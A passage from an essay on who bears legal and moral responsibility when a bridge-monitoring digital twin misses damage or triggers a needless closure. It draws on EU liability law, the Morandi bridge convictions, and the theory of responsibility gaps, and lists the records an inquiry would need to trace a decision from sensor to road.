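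Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. This would be hard for families who know only that the bridge fell while a screen showed it as safe. Once claimants present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The release notes would be the most important evidence here. If the supplier doesn't comply, the court presumes that the twin was defective. It also presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The supplier can rebut these presumptions.

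A missed warning does not by itself prove a defect. If a supplier accurately states that its twin misses 5% of dangerous states, one miss is consistent with the product working as described, and the court has to decide whether the public was entitled to a safer one. The imaginary twin's treatment of missing data is easier to challenge as a defect, because no user would expect it to treat a failed sensor as a sign of safety.

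Breaching a mandatory safety requirement can also create a presumption that the product is defective. The AI Act's high-risk duties start almost a year after the directive's rules, so claimants who sue over a bridge monitor in the meantime cannot use those duties to establish the presumption.

### When the closure was needless

In the reverse case, the same twin indicates that the bridge is about to fail, the engineer closes it for six weeks, and an investigation finds that the steel is sound. A sensor had drifted after a repair, and the model's data did not include a winter that cold.

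A closure that turns out to be needless is not necessarily wrongful, because courts normally judge a decision on what people knew when they made it. As the earlier cost example showed, closing can be right even when nearly all alarms are false. The owner would be easier to criticise if it kept the bridge shut for five weeks after an inspection had ruled out damage, or if it had bought the twin without asking for its false alarm rate.

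People who lose money when a twin's error closes a road have little recourse against the supplier. The EU Product Liability Directive does not cover pure economic loss, such as a haulier's extra fuel or a shop's lost custom, and many national laws restrict compensation for it. The AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions expressly excludes critical infrastructure. If a patient dies in an ambulance on the diversion, the death is a harm that can be compensated, but her family would have to show that the shorter route would have saved her.

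A supplier that may have to pay for a missed warning but not for an unnecessary road closure has a reason to set the twin's trigger levels low. The owner can counter this by including the rates of both missed warnings and false alarms in the contract, since penalties for false alarms alone would encourage the supplier to set trigger levels too high.

The engineer faces a similar pressure. If she overrules the twin and the bridge falls, there will be a record that she ignored a warning, but she will probably never have to defend herself in court for following the twin and closing the bridge needlessly. Fear of liability can therefore give the twin more authority in practice than its accuracy justifies, at least for warnings.

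### The Morandi convictions

A trial in Genoa shows how judges divide blame when people fail to monitor a bridge properly, though no court ruling is available on a collapse blamed on a digital twin. A 200-metre section of the Morandi motorway bridge fell on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. On 16 July 2026 the court convicted 32 of the 57 defendants (Barry and Hendrie, 2026, *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted*). *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (Savonanews, 2026) lists 24 acquittals and one case that ended because the defendant had died, though other reports include expired charges among the 24.

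| Role of the convicted person | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Former chief executive of Autostrade per l'Italia, the motorway operator | 12 years |
| Autostrade's former head of maintenance | 11 years |
| Former chief executive of SPEA, its engineering subsidiary | 5 years 6 months |
| Former head of motorway concession oversight at the transport ministry | 5 years |

The ministry official's sentence comes from Sky TG24's *Crollo Ponte Morandi, 8 anni fa la tragedia* (2026). The court thus held people responsible at the road operator, the engineering firm that had to examine the bridge, and the ministry that had to supervise both. In a summary of its findings, it called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable" and pointed to defects affecting one of the stay cables. It cited a 1967 public works circular in finding that some defendants at the operator and the engineering firm had not done the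 required monitoring. It also found that some ministry officials had not properly overseen Autostrade's safety monitoring.

Lawyers for the chief executive, Giovanni Castellucci, said he had relied on Italy's leading engineers, and one lawyer argued that nobody had ever reported a safety risk, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ponte Morandi* (2026). The owner or manager of a twin could similarly argue that it had always shown the bridge to be safe. Castellucci's conviction suggests that such reliance does not protect an executive when the required checks are missing, but it does not show how the judges weighed the argument.

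The court's full reasoning was due within 90 days according to Savonanews and within six months according to Barry and Hendrie. Italian procedure allows 90 days and one extension of up to 90 more, which may explain the difference. Castellucci's lawyers have announced an appeal, and under Italian law the convictions are not final until the appeals end.

Raffaele Caruso, a lawyer who welcomed the verdict, said that two of the three identical pylons had shown the same defect, and that from 1993 no one seriously asked about the third. Similarly, if a twin misses damage on one bridge, every owner using the same model on the same type of structure has reason to ask whether their twin has missed similar damage.

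Autostrade and its subsidiary avoided the uncertainty of a trial as corporate defendants by paying about 30 million euros under a settlement. Individuals received prison sentences, and this difference helps explain why Castellucci's lawyers spoke of a scapegoat.

### Whether learned systems leave a gap in responsibility

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can justly hold responsible. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it, and neither the developer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict everything it will do after training.

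The argument is strongest for a single output, because nobody at the imaginary bridge chose or foresaw that morning's estimate. But they could foresee the kind of error, since everyone who buys a damage detector knows that it will miss some damage, just as an employer knows that staff will make mistakes without knowing which. People can therefore be responsible for relying on the twin, for how they tested it and for what they removed when they installed it.

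Owners' legal duties can also make them accountable for a twin's errors. Under section 58 of the Highways Act 1980, a highway authority in England has a defence if it took reasonable care to keep the road safe. It cannot rely on having hired a competent person for the maintenance unless it also proves that it gave proper instructions and that the person followed them. The American rule on delegation has a similar effect. If an owner cannot delegate its duty to a qualified engineering firm, it is unlikely to be able to delegate it to the firm's software.

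The University of Bath policy brief *Who is accountable when a digital twin gets it wrong?* recommends that owners of buildings, infrastructure and heritage sites keep clear responsibility for safety-critical decisions and regularly check digital twins against the real asset (University of Bath, *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards*, 2026). It also recommends that government and standards bodies set minimum data requirements and clarify who is legally and operationally accountable. The strictest rules would apply where a wrong output could cause deaths, cut off essential services or destroy irreplaceable heritage.

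The brief came out of an event with experts from universities, industry and government, held as part of the project described in SafeDT's *Safe Digital Twins for the Built Environment*. Participants named poor data, unchecked models and overreliance on automated outputs as sources of risk, and regarded them as failures of the whole system rather than isolated glitches. These are expert judgments, not counts of actual failures, but the imaginary collapse is the kind of case the participants had in mind. The brief's recommendation to check models against the real structure is the hardest to follow, because much of a bridge's condition is hidden.

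Duties that owners cannot delegate only partly answer Matthias, because they establish who must act and who must pay, while blame and punishment depend on personal fault. If the owner had tested the twin well, kept up its inspections and closed the structure promptly after every fault, and the twin still missed a rare form of corrosion, there might be compensation to pay but nobody to punish. Engineers have always faced a similar problem with undetectable flaws in steel bars. The absence of anyone to punish becomes objectionable when an organisation buys software that no one can examine and then attributes its own ignorance to bad luck.

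A more common injustice may be blaming the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator with little real control can be blamed when an automated system fails. The engineer who approved the imaginary bridge every morning is an obvious candidate. Her signature gave her formal authority, but the display, the workload and the missing fault report largely determined what she signed. An inquiry can treat her fairly only if it can reconstruct what she saw and what she could have done about it.

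### Records an inquiry would need

To find out where the error arose, investigators have to follow one decision from the sensor to the road.

| What investigators need to establish | Record |
|---|---|
| What the sensors measured | Raw readings with times, faults, outages and repairs |
| What the software did with them | Model version, settings, trigger levels and a copy that still runs |
| What people saw | The screen and alerts as displayed, with the stated uncertainty |
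| What they decided | The action, time, name and authority of the person, and the alternatives available |
| Why they decided it | The engineer's judgment before and after seeing the output, with her reasons |

Investigators must be able to reproduce a past output by running the version of the model used at the time on the same data. Otherwise they cannot tell whether an estimate changed because the bridge changed or because the model was later updated. If the model has kept learning, the owner has to save a copy every time it changes. The owner also needs to record what the display showed, because an accurate calculation can still mislead if the screen doesn't show that half the data is missing.

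An engineer who approves the same bridge every morning cannot write out her reasons each time, but she can record a standing reason, such as "all sensors live, last inspection clear", that the software withdraws as soon as either part stops being true. The owner should also log unanswered alarms, because inaction can determine the outcome without anyone signing a decision.

The AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, a period better suited to many computer systems than to bridges, where damage can grow for decades. The right to compensation under the Product Liability Directive also generally lasts for ten years after the manufacturer placed the product on the market. At the rate of the Stennertbrücke's system, ten years of raw data would come to over 20 terabytes, which would cost little to store compared with running the sensors. Owners who do not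 want to store that much could keep full data from around alarms, faults and updates, along with samples from ordinary days. Investigators would need those samples to tell whether the pattern before a collapse was unusual.

Someone other than the supplier should hold a copy of the records, because the supplier may be a defendant. The owner also has an interest in the outcome. An independent archive, or at least a digital fingerprint of each file lodged with a third party, would make later changes detectable. The archive should also store recommendations and approvals separately, as Shinohara's pilot in Utsunomiya did.

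Storing records proves little by itself, and techUK (2026), a British technology trade body, says much the same about policies and risk registers. An owner can test its archive each year by picking a past decision at random and asking an engineer who was not involved to reconstruct it. At the imaginary bridge, this test during any earlier sensor outage would have shown a gap in the raw data while the reassuring estimates continued without a break.
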